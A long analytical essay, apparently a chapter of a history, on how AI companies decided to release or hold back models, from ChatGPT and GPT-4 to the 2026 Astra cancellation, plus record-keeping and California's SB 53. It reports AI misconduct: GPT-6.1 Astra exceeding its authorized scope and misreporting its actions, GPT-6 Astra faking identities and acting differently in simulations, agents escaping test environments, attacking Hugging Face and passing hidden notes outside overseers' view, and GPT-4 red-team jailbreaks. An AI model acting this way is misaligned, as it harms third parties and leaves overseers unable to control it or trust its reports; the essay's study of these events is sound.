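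OpenAI clearly did some of this. Customers could choose a personality by the fall of 2025. GPT-5, released that August, flattered less, and psychiatrists at Stanford University and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI also said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not carry too much weight.

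But many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI quickly gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers. Altman said in October that it was "a model that was causing some users harm that they really didn't want," and OpenAI kept it available until February 2026. People briefed on its retirement told the *Journal* that officials had found its potential for harm difficult to contain. OpenAI had reasons for keeping the model, since adults had asked for it and had to select it themselves, and the company was sending some sensitive conversations to other models. Even so, rereleasing a model with known behavior problems is hard to reconcile with a rule that such problems block launches.

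Competition also brought back the old priorities. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In December Altman, believing the company had dealt with the worst effects, ordered it to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals." That month, executives overruled employees who had asked for more time to improve GPT-5.2, according to the article Low reposted. Those employees may have been worried about quality in general, so this doesn't prove a broken promise, but nothing published shows how OpenAI weighed their objection. The release that OpenAI called off in September 2026 doesn't settle the matter, because a model staying within its authorization is closer to an ordinary safety concern than flattery is.

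### A post-mortem by the company at fault

The longer post is good evidence for the steps of the process and the order of events. OpenAI wrote it within a week of the release, more than three months before the Raine lawsuit, and admitted things that a company preparing for court would probably have left out. The most damaging admission, that OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' doubts, matches what employees told the *Times* six months later.

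Engineers often leave individuals' names out of outage reports so that colleagues will report their own mistakes without fear. That is a good reason for the post-mortem not to name a designer or an engineer, but OpenAI could still have said which position has the authority to approve an update. A good outage report would also include measurements, and OpenAI didn't say how many people took part in the A/B test, how long it ran, by how much users preferred HH, or how many testers objected.

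OpenAI also had an interest in how it described the failure. It presented the episode mainly as a "blind spot" in its tests, which better tests can fix. Willison thought the biggest miss was the decision to favor automated evaluations and A/B tests over the judgment of the people doing the vibe checks. OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. By late July, according to Georgetown Law, it had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

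State governments may find out more. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general, acting for a coalition of 42 states, subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and on how the company keeps users engaged (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would respond "constructively." In October, eight states sued the company, alleging among other things that it had engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The A/B test results and the messages in Model Behavior's Slack channel are the kind of records the subpoena covers, and they would show what the people who approved HH had been told.

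## Releases that were tested longer or held back

The cases so far were all quick releases, so they can't show what a slower decision would have changed. The few releases that companies tested for longer, postponed or canceled provide some evidence. The closest comparison is GPT-4, which OpenAI was testing while it prepared and launched ChatGPT.

### GPT-4's months of testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it about seven months later, on March 14, 2023. It said in the announcement that it had spent six months working on making the model safer, but gave the figure as eight months in the system card.

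More than 50 outside specialists, in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security, tried to get dangerous answers out of GPT-4, and OpenAI used what they found to improve later versions of the model. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without help, and found that early versions were ineffective at this. OpenAI reported that the finished model was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for prohibited content. By comparison, ChatGPT's team had about two weeks for most of its adversarial testing.

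Even with the longer schedule, the center's testers never had the version that OpenAI released, which was more capable in some relevant ways. In 2025, a former employee also complained about testing unfinished "checkpoints".

Nathan Labenz, one of the outside testers, described the work much less favorably in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an essay from November 2023. He recalled that OpenAI had emailed him access in August 2022 because his company, Waymark, was a customer. Within hours he thought the model would change the world. The OpenAI staff he spoke to agreed that it was stronger than earlier models but weren't sure it would catch on. Expectations for ChatGPT were similarly low three months later.

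Labenz asked to join the red team and tested GPT-4 for two months, 80 hours a week. By his account, only half of the roughly 30 participants were engaged, and most had little skill at writing prompts. OpenAI gave them hardly any guidance or feedback. The first version did whatever the user asked, and in one role-play it suggested killing leaders of the AI field and named them. OpenAI later supplied a version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but the model still did not refuse when Labenz asked how to kill as many people as possible.

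He told OpenAI that he supported the launch because GPT-4 would do far more good than harm. But he also said that the company did not have the model under control and that its successor might be too dangerous to release. He asked, "Are there established pre-conditions for this model's release?" OpenAI said it couldn't tell him anything about that.

He then took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not used it. Another red teamer told OpenAI about the conversation, and the company removed him from the project for talking to outsiders. According to Labenz, staff also told the director that he could not be trusted, and she wrote back that she would handle the matter internally. His account is consistent with Toner's testimony that OpenAI showed the board GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. It also suggests that a director can learn little from a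 demonstration. Labenz blamed both the company and the director, because she could have asked for access.

He had reason to resent OpenAI, and he wrote a year after the events, in the days following Altman's firing. But he gave the company "a ton of credit" for its later work on safety and said it had earned much of his trust. He also saw only the first months of the testing. The red team may have grown from the 30 people he cited to the 50 OpenAI cited, and staff may have run tests that they never showed outsiders.

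His unanswered question matters more than his complaints about the red team, because a formal review needs stated criteria as well as time. OpenAI spent seven months on GPT-4 without telling its testers what result would delay the release, though it may have had criteria and kept them private. The Deployment Safety Board had at least some part in approving GPT-4's features, but OpenAI seems to have used the months of testing mostly to improve the model. Microsoft also gave the public access to early versions before OpenAI released GPT-4, first through Bing in India and then through the Bing preview.

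The improvement was worthwhile but incomplete. A prompt that Labenz first used in 2022 to make the model act as a scammer worked on every version until GPT-4 Turbo refused it in November 2023. Even then, he could get the same result with a subtler prompt.

Labenz also viewed ChatGPT more favorably than most critics did. He welcomed its launch on GPT-3.5 because it meant OpenAI was trying out its safety training on a weaker model first. He also found its controls far more effective than those he had tested, despite the jailbreaks users found on the first day. On this view, the hurried release of ChatGPT was part of the careful release of GPT-4. That plausibly describes what happened, since OpenAI did use lessons from ChatGPT to improve GPT-4, but it doesn't explain why the trial had to be open to everybody.

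### The chatbot Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had a chatbot months before ChatGPT came out. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, it wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company said it was careful about demonstrating advanced AI capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress in them. It began to offer Claude once the best public models had narrowed the gap, and opened it to customers on March 14, 2023, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4. *Time* later reported that Anthropic had also wanted to do more internal testing and had feared setting off a race.

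In April 2022 Anthropic's researchers published a paper on training a "helpful and harmless" assistant with human feedback, which is good evidence that the chatbot existed. The evidence for why the company held it back is weaker, because Anthropic explained this after ChatGPT's success, when holding back looked both prudent and expensive. In 2022 it was a small company without a consumer product, and a year of research without a launch may have suited it anyway.

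Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back was probably informal too, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what a model can do, dates only from September 2023. The people who made the decision judged the risks differently from Altman. Without a rule, each company's leaders could do what they thought best, and they could reverse a decision to wait as easily as a decision to launch.

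*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the two companies. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote it while Toner was on OpenAI's board. The paper is about costly signals, actions that make a promise believable because anyone who didn't mean it would lose too much by taking them. For example, a company sends a costly signal when it gives up sales for safety, but not when it only says it cares about safety.

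Imbrie, Daniels and Toner counted GPT-4's system card as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, but thought ChatGPT's launch had overshadowed it. They acknowledged that OpenAI presumably saw no need to test ChatGPT in detail because GPT-3.5 was already in wide use, but criticized the launch for pushing competitors to speed up or get around their own safety reviews. They wrote that Anthropic had avoided adding to this pressure by not releasing its own product until another company had a similar one on the market, and had accepted the loss of revenue. They added that hardly anyone noticed this signal because Anthropic had put its explanation in the middle of a long document.

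Altman complained to Toner about the paper, according to the *New York Times*, and the dispute became part of the background to his firing. Labenz rightly called the analysis mild by any standard. Toner wasn't a neutral observer, because she was one of the directors who had not heard about ChatGPT in advance. But the paper's account of the launch relies on published reports that others have since confirmed.

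The paper's reading of Anthropic's delay as a costly signal is easier to doubt. A signal is costly only if the sender knows roughly what it is giving up. Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected a chatbot to attract a million users in a week, and Anthropic's leaders probably didn't either. Anthropic gave up a great deal by waiting, but in the spring of 2022 its leaders may have expected to lose little.

The companies' roles later changed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work on models over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

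### Whether ChatGPT started a race

The best evidence that ChatGPT started a race comes from Google. Its "code red" came within weeks of the launch, and Jen Gennai's recorded account of the order to fast-track AI projects shows fairly well how a rival's product affected Google's safety review.

Microsoft's engineers began working with GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022, so the company was already planning a chatbot for Bing before anyone there had seen ChatGPT succeed. ChatGPT may still have affected the launch date.

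OpenAI wrote in GPT-4's system card that competition could lower safety standards and speed up AI development, and gave this risk as one reason for testing the model for so long. It had also asked expert forecasters how the way it launched GPT-4 would affect the pace of development. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the model more quietly would each reduce the acceleration. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March anyway. None of ChatGPT's makers has described a similar exercise for ChatGPT's launch, and it might not have helped, because a forecaster who expected 50,000 users would not have predicted a race.

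Defenders of the launch reply that the race would have happened without it. Meta had put its BlenderBot 3 chatbot online in August 2022, and the startup Character.AI had opened its site that September. Neither alarmed Google, so a public chatbot alone was not enough to start the race. ChatGPT was better and free, and another company would probably have released something as good before long. By late 2023, so many lines of research were succeeding at once that even Labenz found it more convincing when OpenAI claimed that nobody could realistically avoid very powerful AI. But even if powerful AI was coming sooner or later, that doesn't mean Google had to shorten its reviews that winter.

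A second reply, which has some merit, is that the public and governments needed to see what AI could do while it was still fairly weak. Britain held its AI Safety Summit within a year of ChatGPT's launch, and OpenAI and Microsoft described their joint safety board's procedures in papers for the summit. ChatGPT helped create some of the pressure for formal review, although a smaller release might also have alerted governments.

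Labenz favored rapidly adopting existing models and pausing the training of much larger ones. By that standard, launching ChatGPT was harmless because it was built on an old model. But successful products attract the money that pays for larger models, and OpenAI was seeking a very large investment when it launched ChatGPT.

ChatGPT probably brought the competition forward by some months and led Google to loosen its review. Little evidence supports the stronger claim that there would have been no race without it.

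### Two versions of Astra

OpenAI's 2026 releases are a better test of written criteria. In August, the company said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

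On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra met the critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Given the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model during development and before release. OpenAI added protections, described in *Safety overview* (2026), and released Astra on September 3.

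Here a threshold OpenAI had written down beforehand led it to delay a product it wanted to sell, though only by four weeks. OpenAI can also change the criteria. In April 2025, as Fortune reported, the company revised its framework so that it might consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier limit had been "medium." OpenAI defended Astra's release by citing its safeguards rather than its rivals, but formal rules, like informal decisions, can make allowances for competition.

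On September 28, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, and the company confirmed it the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorized scope and one of whether it reported its own actions accurately.

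The two faults are worse together. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to repair one program, and the agent also changes the settings of the server that runs it. The owner can undo the change if the agent reports it, but otherwise may not find out until something breaks.

In 2026, OpenAI held back the new model because of how it compared with the old one, GPT-6 Astra. Schulman had justified releasing ChatGPT in 2022 by comparing it with models already on the market. Astra had set a demanding standard. In a test based on an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, it went beyond its authorized target in 0 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*.

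But a standard of this kind depends on the safety of the earlier model. Jackson (2026) pointed out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that, on the day the cancellation became public, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. In the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and argued against accurate security reports. It often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, so its behavior in real use may differ. Still, OpenAI's test and the institute's give very different pictures of the benchmark model.

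Jain explained the decision publicly, but that doesn't establish that she made it. Jackson called it "seemingly unilateral," meaning that OpenAI made it without government involvement. He credited the company with taking its duties seriously, but argued in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, that it should not make such decisions. He said that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to secure its models internally and had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He also cited financial pressure, since customers were already promising to switch to Anthropic and competitors that were behind had strong incentives to ignore safety concerns. He wanted a legal framework under which governments assess models before release.

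One of Jackson's readers objected that only a model's creator can decide not to release it. That is true, but it doesn't conflict with Jackson's main point, because a company could still withhold a model if the government had a check on releases. A better objection is that an outside reviewer depends on the company for information. Nobody in government could have acted on GPT-6.1's deception scores unless OpenAI had shared them or officials had run similar tests. Governments can also have motives of their own. The US government had already asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, without a published rule or criteria.

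Researchers who commented in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the cancellation and shared Jackson's worry. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said people need a way to find out how companies make such decisions, and noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying in scope. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate odd, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

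Jackson expected people to call the cancellation a stunt to excite investors and the public. He doubted that it was, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, and he thought scrapping a model a day before OpenAI's annual developer event would hurt the company. In the CSET paper's terms, the cancellation was a costly signal, and this time the company knew what it stood to lose.

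### The warnings about monitoring

A day later, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) described a much less careful company. Two employees had emailed top executives, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The workers said OpenAI added no security protocols, according to Business Standard's copy of the article. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organizations.

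The *Times* had seen the messages, so this account, unlike the story of ChatGPT, includes a record of the objection from before anyone knew the outcome. The paper's sources chose which messages to show it, but the company later conceded much of the substance. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the agents had left each other notes for months on a message board that staff didn't know about, and OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads." Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called keeping track of agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring."

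In a Chinese summary of the article by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety concern seriously, has channels for reporting them, and has slowed some of its research, but recognizes that it needs to improve faster. The summary also reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic had disclosed escapes by their own models, so the executives' answer may reflect how the industry worked more than recklessness specific to OpenAI. Employees said that Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions and that Altman was not deeply involved, but this doesn't identify who answered the emails.

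The executives dismissed the warnings before the attacks and canceled GPT-6.1 after them, so the contrast between the emails and the cancellation may reflect a lesson learned rather than hypocrisy. The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to build the test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 0 percent, and it probably also taught the company to take overstepping seriously as a reason not to release a model. If so, the formal review worked in September because an earlier failure had shown the reviewers what to look for, though the two employees had pointed out part of this months earlier.

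The attacks also happened before any launch. A review that decides only whether to release a model, as the joint safety board with Microsoft did, comes too late to prevent harm the model does during testing. A release date set in advance can make that testing dangerous, because it discourages people from pausing to watch the model.

Employees may now be less willing to send such warnings. Soon after the cancellation, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak and colleagues told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI denies punishing the three for being outspoken and says they mishandled sensitive information. Whatever the reason for the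 firings, such fear would leave fewer objections on record.

### How far the comparisons reach

Companies review some releases more strictly because they cannot withdraw them later. In July 2025 Altman also postponed a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish, saying that his team needed more time to test "high-risk areas." Aidan Clark, who led the research, explained, "This one can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the model that August.

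| Release | Delay | Stated reason | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About a year, to March 2023 | Safety research, and not speeding up a race | Anthropic's statement, at about the time of release |
| GPT-4 | About seven months, to March 2023 | Testing and improvement | OpenAI's launch documents |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | A few weeks, to August 2025 | Tests of high-risk areas | Altman's post on X |
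| GPT-6 Astra | About four weeks, to September 2026 | Critical cyber capability | OpenAI told Axios |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Canceled in September 2026 | Overstepping and inaccurate reports | A newspaper report, which OpenAI confirmed |

Five cases, four of them from one company, are too few to support a general rule, and they are known only because somebody disclosed or leaked them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described OpenAI's decision to slow GPT-6 Astra as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Companies have little reason to announce that they dropped a model nobody was expecting, so outsiders cannot tell whether formal reviews rarely stop a release or often do so without the public knowing.

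Companies also tend to test a model longer when they think it is more dangerous, so a carefully tested model may do more harm than a hastily tested one even if testing helps. GPT-4 was tested far more than ChatGPT's first model but was also far more capable, so a worse record after release would not show that testing was ineffective. No one can know how GPT-6.1 Astra would have affected its users.

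The partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft accidentally produced the closest thing to a controlled comparison between releasing a model early and testing it longer. Bing's early version of GPT-4 threatened users and declared its love to a journalist, while the finished version that OpenAI released in March 2023 never became known for similar behavior. Some of the difference is surely due to Microsoft's hidden instructions and the search results that Bing fed into the model. But OpenAI had warned Microsoft that reducing the bizarre replies might take time, and it gave its own version another five weeks before release.

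## What was written down, and what the rules now require

A few documents written at the time of these launches have become public, nearly all through lawsuits or leaks. Companies also publish system cards, sometimes weeks after a release. Since 2025, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require some of this paperwork.

### Emails, recordings and screenshots

On October 1, 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, Altman emailed OpenAI's board that the company wanted to build a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to release it "soon, before Stability or someone else does," referring to Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly capable models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The email became public as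 evidence in Musk's lawsuit, and Willison posted an excerpt in July 2026.

The excerpt doesn't mention ChatGPT, but it makes fear of rivals a more believable motive for that launch, because Altman privately told his directors that beating a competitor was a reason to hurry.

The email also makes his silence about ChatGPT harder to defend. He told the board about release plans when he thought they mattered, and he promised to say more at its next meeting. The plan in the email arguably deserved the directors' attention more than a demo did, because a company can't take back a model once people have copies of it. However, OpenAI launched ChatGPT within two months of the email, but released no language model that people could copy until August 2025. Toner testified that the outside directors learned of the ChatGPT launch on social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of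 ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

Five other internal records bear on the cases in this history.

| Record | Date | Subject | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's email to the board | October 2022 | Plan to release a small open model | Evidence in Musk's lawsuit |
| Recording of Gennai briefing her staff | Winter 2022–23 | Order to fast-track Google's AI projects | Leak to the *New York Times* |
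| Google employees' messages about Bard | February and March 2023 | Objections to the launch | Leak to Bloomberg |
| Schillace's email at Microsoft | March 2023 | The case for being first | Leak to the *New York Times* |
| Murati's screenshots | 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board | Sutskever's memo, then Musk's lawsuit |
| OpenAI employees' emails to executives | Months before the Hugging Face attack | Poor monitoring of models during tests | Leak to the *New York Times* |

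None of these records shows anyone approving a launch. The leaks consist mostly of objections and orders to hurry. The exhibits from Musk's trial include texts Murati and Nadella exchanged in the days after Altman's firing, but these have little to do with testing at OpenAI.

### Sutskever's disappearing messages

In the fall of 2023, Sutskever assembled the largest known collection of internal material about OpenAI's management. According to the *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026, he and like-minded colleagues gathered about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents and added explanations. They photographed some of it with a phone, apparently to avoid detection on company devices. Sutskever then sent his memos to the outside directors as disappearing messages.

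Sutskever explained some of this in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. The outside directors had asked him for the memo, and he thought the request most likely came from Adam D'Angelo, who had wanted to know whether he had screenshots. He didn't send the memo to Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." He used a disappearing email because he feared leaks. Besides the 52-page memo about Altman, he wrote a similar one about Brockman, which may account for the rest of the seventy pages.

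OpenAI's directors oversaw the company and could have asked it for minutes or the safety board's files. They asked a colleague for screenshots instead, presumably because a formal request would have alerted Altman. The screenshots were vivid evidence of how executives talked to each other, but a poor way to find out whether the safety board had approved a particular feature on a particular date.

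Sutskever seems to have recognized the problem. He testified that secondhand knowledge "is an invitation for further investigation" and that the process leading to the firing had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

The messages soon resurfaced. Lawyers have copies, and the memo about Altman became Exhibit 19 at the deposition. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who wrote the *New Yorker* article, spoke to more than a hundred people close to Altman. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said they had found no single conclusive piece of evidence, only many small episodes that added up. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the article as calling the documents "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations." Farrow mentioned an allegation that Altman had deceived directors and executives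 about the safety testing a product required. That sounds like the GPT-4 episodes the witnesses described in court, so it probably isn't separate evidence.

According to Tech Brew, the reporters also had more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, so his notes can't cover any of the launches discussed here.

### An investigation without a written report

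OpenAI had a chance to produce a proper account of these events. On December 8, 2023, three weeks after the firing, a special committee of its board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the lawyers had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. No one else who has published anything about the firing is known to have seen as much evidence.

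The public got a summary a few paragraphs long. It includes the finding that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the firing. It also states that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal." It doesn't mention ChatGPT, the three additions to GPT-4, the test in India or GPT-4 Turbo, although McCauley later agreed under oath that all four had contributed to the firing. The lawyers may have looked into all four, in which case they probably know how many of the three additions had approval.

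Journalists at first assumed that a longer document existed. OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) stated that the lawyers had submitted their report and that OpenAI had not published it. eDiscovery Today's *Sam Altman May Control* (2026), a legal trade site's commentary on the *New Yorker* investigation, stated that WilmerHale had given only oral briefings and produced no written report. OpenAI's announcement fits the later version better, because it describes several briefings to the committee and does not mention a written report.

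Law firms often report orally, since an opponent in court can't demand a document that nobody wrote. OpenAI had good reason to be careful, because Musk had first sued it about a week before the announcement. But the decision means that the only account of the most thorough inquiry comes from a committee of the board that had taken Altman back. eDiscovery Today reports that Altman had coordinated with Nadella in choosing two of that board's members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Employees have also criticized the investigation. Their suspicion may be unfair to the lawyers, but without a written report OpenAI has little evidence to answer it.

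### Google's deleted chats

Google discouraged written records for years before it launched Bard. Three federal judges have criticized the company for failing to preserve employees' chats, all in antitrust cases unrelated to AI safety.

Google generally kept messages in its chat tool for between 30 days and 18 months if "history" was on, and deleted them after 24 hours if it was off. According to a motion filed by the US Justice Department, history was off by default for many chats, including every conversation between two people, and anyone who wanted to keep a chat had to change the setting for that chat.

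The practice dated from 2008, according to PYMNTS. It continued after the government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, when the company had a legal duty to keep evidence. PYMNTS reports that it lasted for three years after the case began, while Above the Law's *Maybe Don't Tweet That Destroying Evidence Subject To Lit Hold* (2024) says it lasted for two years after the duty to preserve evidence took effect. The Justice Department says it ended on February 8, 2023, which supports the shorter estimate.

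Employees knew what the setting was for. *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations*, by the researcher Edelman, quotes Google training material that called chat "better than email" because Google did not retain it, and a chat in which Pichai asked colleagues to change the group's setting to "history off." Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* reports that Pichai admitted marking emails as legally privileged just to show that they were confidential.

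Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled against Google in the search case in August 2024, wrote that he was "taken aback" by how hard Google worked to leave no written trace for regulators and opponents in court. He found that the company had trained its employees, "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence," as quoted in The Star's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024). He imposed no penalty for this because he could decide the case without the missing messages. Judge Leonie Brinkema took the same approach in an online advertising case in April 2025, though she called Google's disregard of the rules systemic and possibly "sanctionable," according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*. In a suit by the game company Epic Games, Judge James Donato went further and allowed the jury to infer that the lost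 chats would have hurt Google. Google denies mishandling evidence.

Google's leaders declared their "code red" in December 2022. If the hundred days Google gave Sissie Hsiao for Bard began then, the company was deleting chats with history off every day for roughly the first two months of her project. Two managers could have settled Bard's schedule in a private chat that winter and left no record. No judge has found that Google deleted messages about Bard, and a company may normally delete routine chats when no lawsuit requires it to keep them. But Google's files may now contain less about the reasons for the launch than they once did. The recording and the screenshots survive because employees made or kept copies.

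### Why so little gets written

Haste explains some of the gaps in the written record. ChatGPT's team had about ten working days around Thanksgiving, and people that rushed write code and test prompts before they write memos. Small teams also write less down, because people write mostly to inform or persuade someone who isn't there, and a handful of colleagues who sit together can settle a launch by talking.

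OpenAI did not have to write a memo explaining ChatGPT's release, and doing so would have been extra work. In 2022 no American law required a company to record why it had released a chatbot, and OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft probably had no authority over ChatGPT.

Legal risk gives people a reason not to write things down even when they have time. A candid message such as "this isn't ready" may ease its writer's conscience, but an opposing lawyer may read it aloud years later. An OpenAI employee who has read about the states' subpoena might well raise the next doubt in person. Many of the surviving records came out through lawsuits, which also give companies a reason to create fewer.

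However, companies have legal reasons to write more down. Donato's ruling shows that missing messages can count against a company. A record also protects a company that was careful, and a company that follows its lawyers' advice to write nothing loses that protection.

Still, the lack of a public document about a launch doesn't mean that nobody thought about it. Lightcap remembers executives spending a whole meeting on ChatGPT, and any notes would be in files that outsiders can't open. OpenAI evidently had at least 30,000 documents that its lawyers considered relevant to Altman's firing, and only a small part has come out. Even evidence given in court can stay hidden. According to Molo, Sutskever's lawyers designated his deposition highly confidential from the start, and only parts of the transcript circulate.

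A missing document means more when someone has looked for it or when a procedure should have produced it, as with the supposed legal exemption for GPT-4 Turbo and Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. By contrast, no one has reported searching OpenAI's files for a memo on the decision to launch ChatGPT and failing to find one.

### System cards that came late

The system card is the main document a developer publishes about a release, but it seldom explains who approved the launch. In July 2023 OpenAI, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish such documents for significant new models. The promise covered only models stronger than the best then available, and the companies decided which ones qualified.

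GPT-4o's card came 87 days after the model. Four releases in 2025 had late cards or none.

| Release | Launch | System card | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI), a tool that searches the web and writes long reports | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | It had tested the tool before launch, and published the card as it widened access |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | The release was "experimental" |
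| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | None | It was "not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI, Musk's AI company) | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | None for the delay; an adviser wrote that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Google repeated the argument it had made about Bard two years earlier. It told the news site TechCrunch that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. But it opened the experimental version to people with free accounts within a week, so, as with Bard, the "experimental" label no longer reflected who could use the product.

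OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 is more reasonable. Two days after GPT-4.1, it released a stronger model, o3, with a full card, and a model that adds no danger arguably needs less paperwork. Schulman had used similar reasoning for ChatGPT in 2022. But GPT-4.1 was better at programming than GPT-4o, which did have a card, so the argument works only if readers accept OpenAI's definition of the frontier. In May 2025 the company published a web page of safety results for its models, including GPT-4.1. The page gives useful scores on standard tests but is less detailed than a card.

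OpenAI rated Deep Research "medium" for cybersecurity risk, the first time one of its models had reached that level. By its own account, it had the rating before the launch, but the public learned of it from the system card more than three weeks after paying customers had started using the tool. OpenAI could have published the rating in a short notice on the first day and the rest of the card later.

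Grok 4 drew the strongest criticism, partly because xAI's chatbot had posted praise of Hitler on X the day before the launch. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the release without safety documentation "reckless," while admitting that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their releases too. Marks works for a competitor and so has an interest in criticizing xAI. But xAI published results six weeks later, and it could probably have done so in July if the tests were already complete.

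A late card doesn't prove that testing was late, but it removes an incentive to finish testing before launch, because a team that must publish its results on launch day has to finish them by then. In September 2026, OpenAI showed that publishing results by launch day is possible when it released its assessment of GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities two days before the model.

### California and New York

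California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, made parts of this voluntary practice a legal duty. The law covers "frontier models," which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later rounds of training. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases such a model or a "substantially modified version" of one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They must also publish and follow a safety framework.

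A company must explain in its framework how it uses its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. This comes close to regulating the launch decision, but the company has to explain only its general method, not its reasons for a particular release. It may black out trade secrets but must keep the full text for five years. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers and requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for them.

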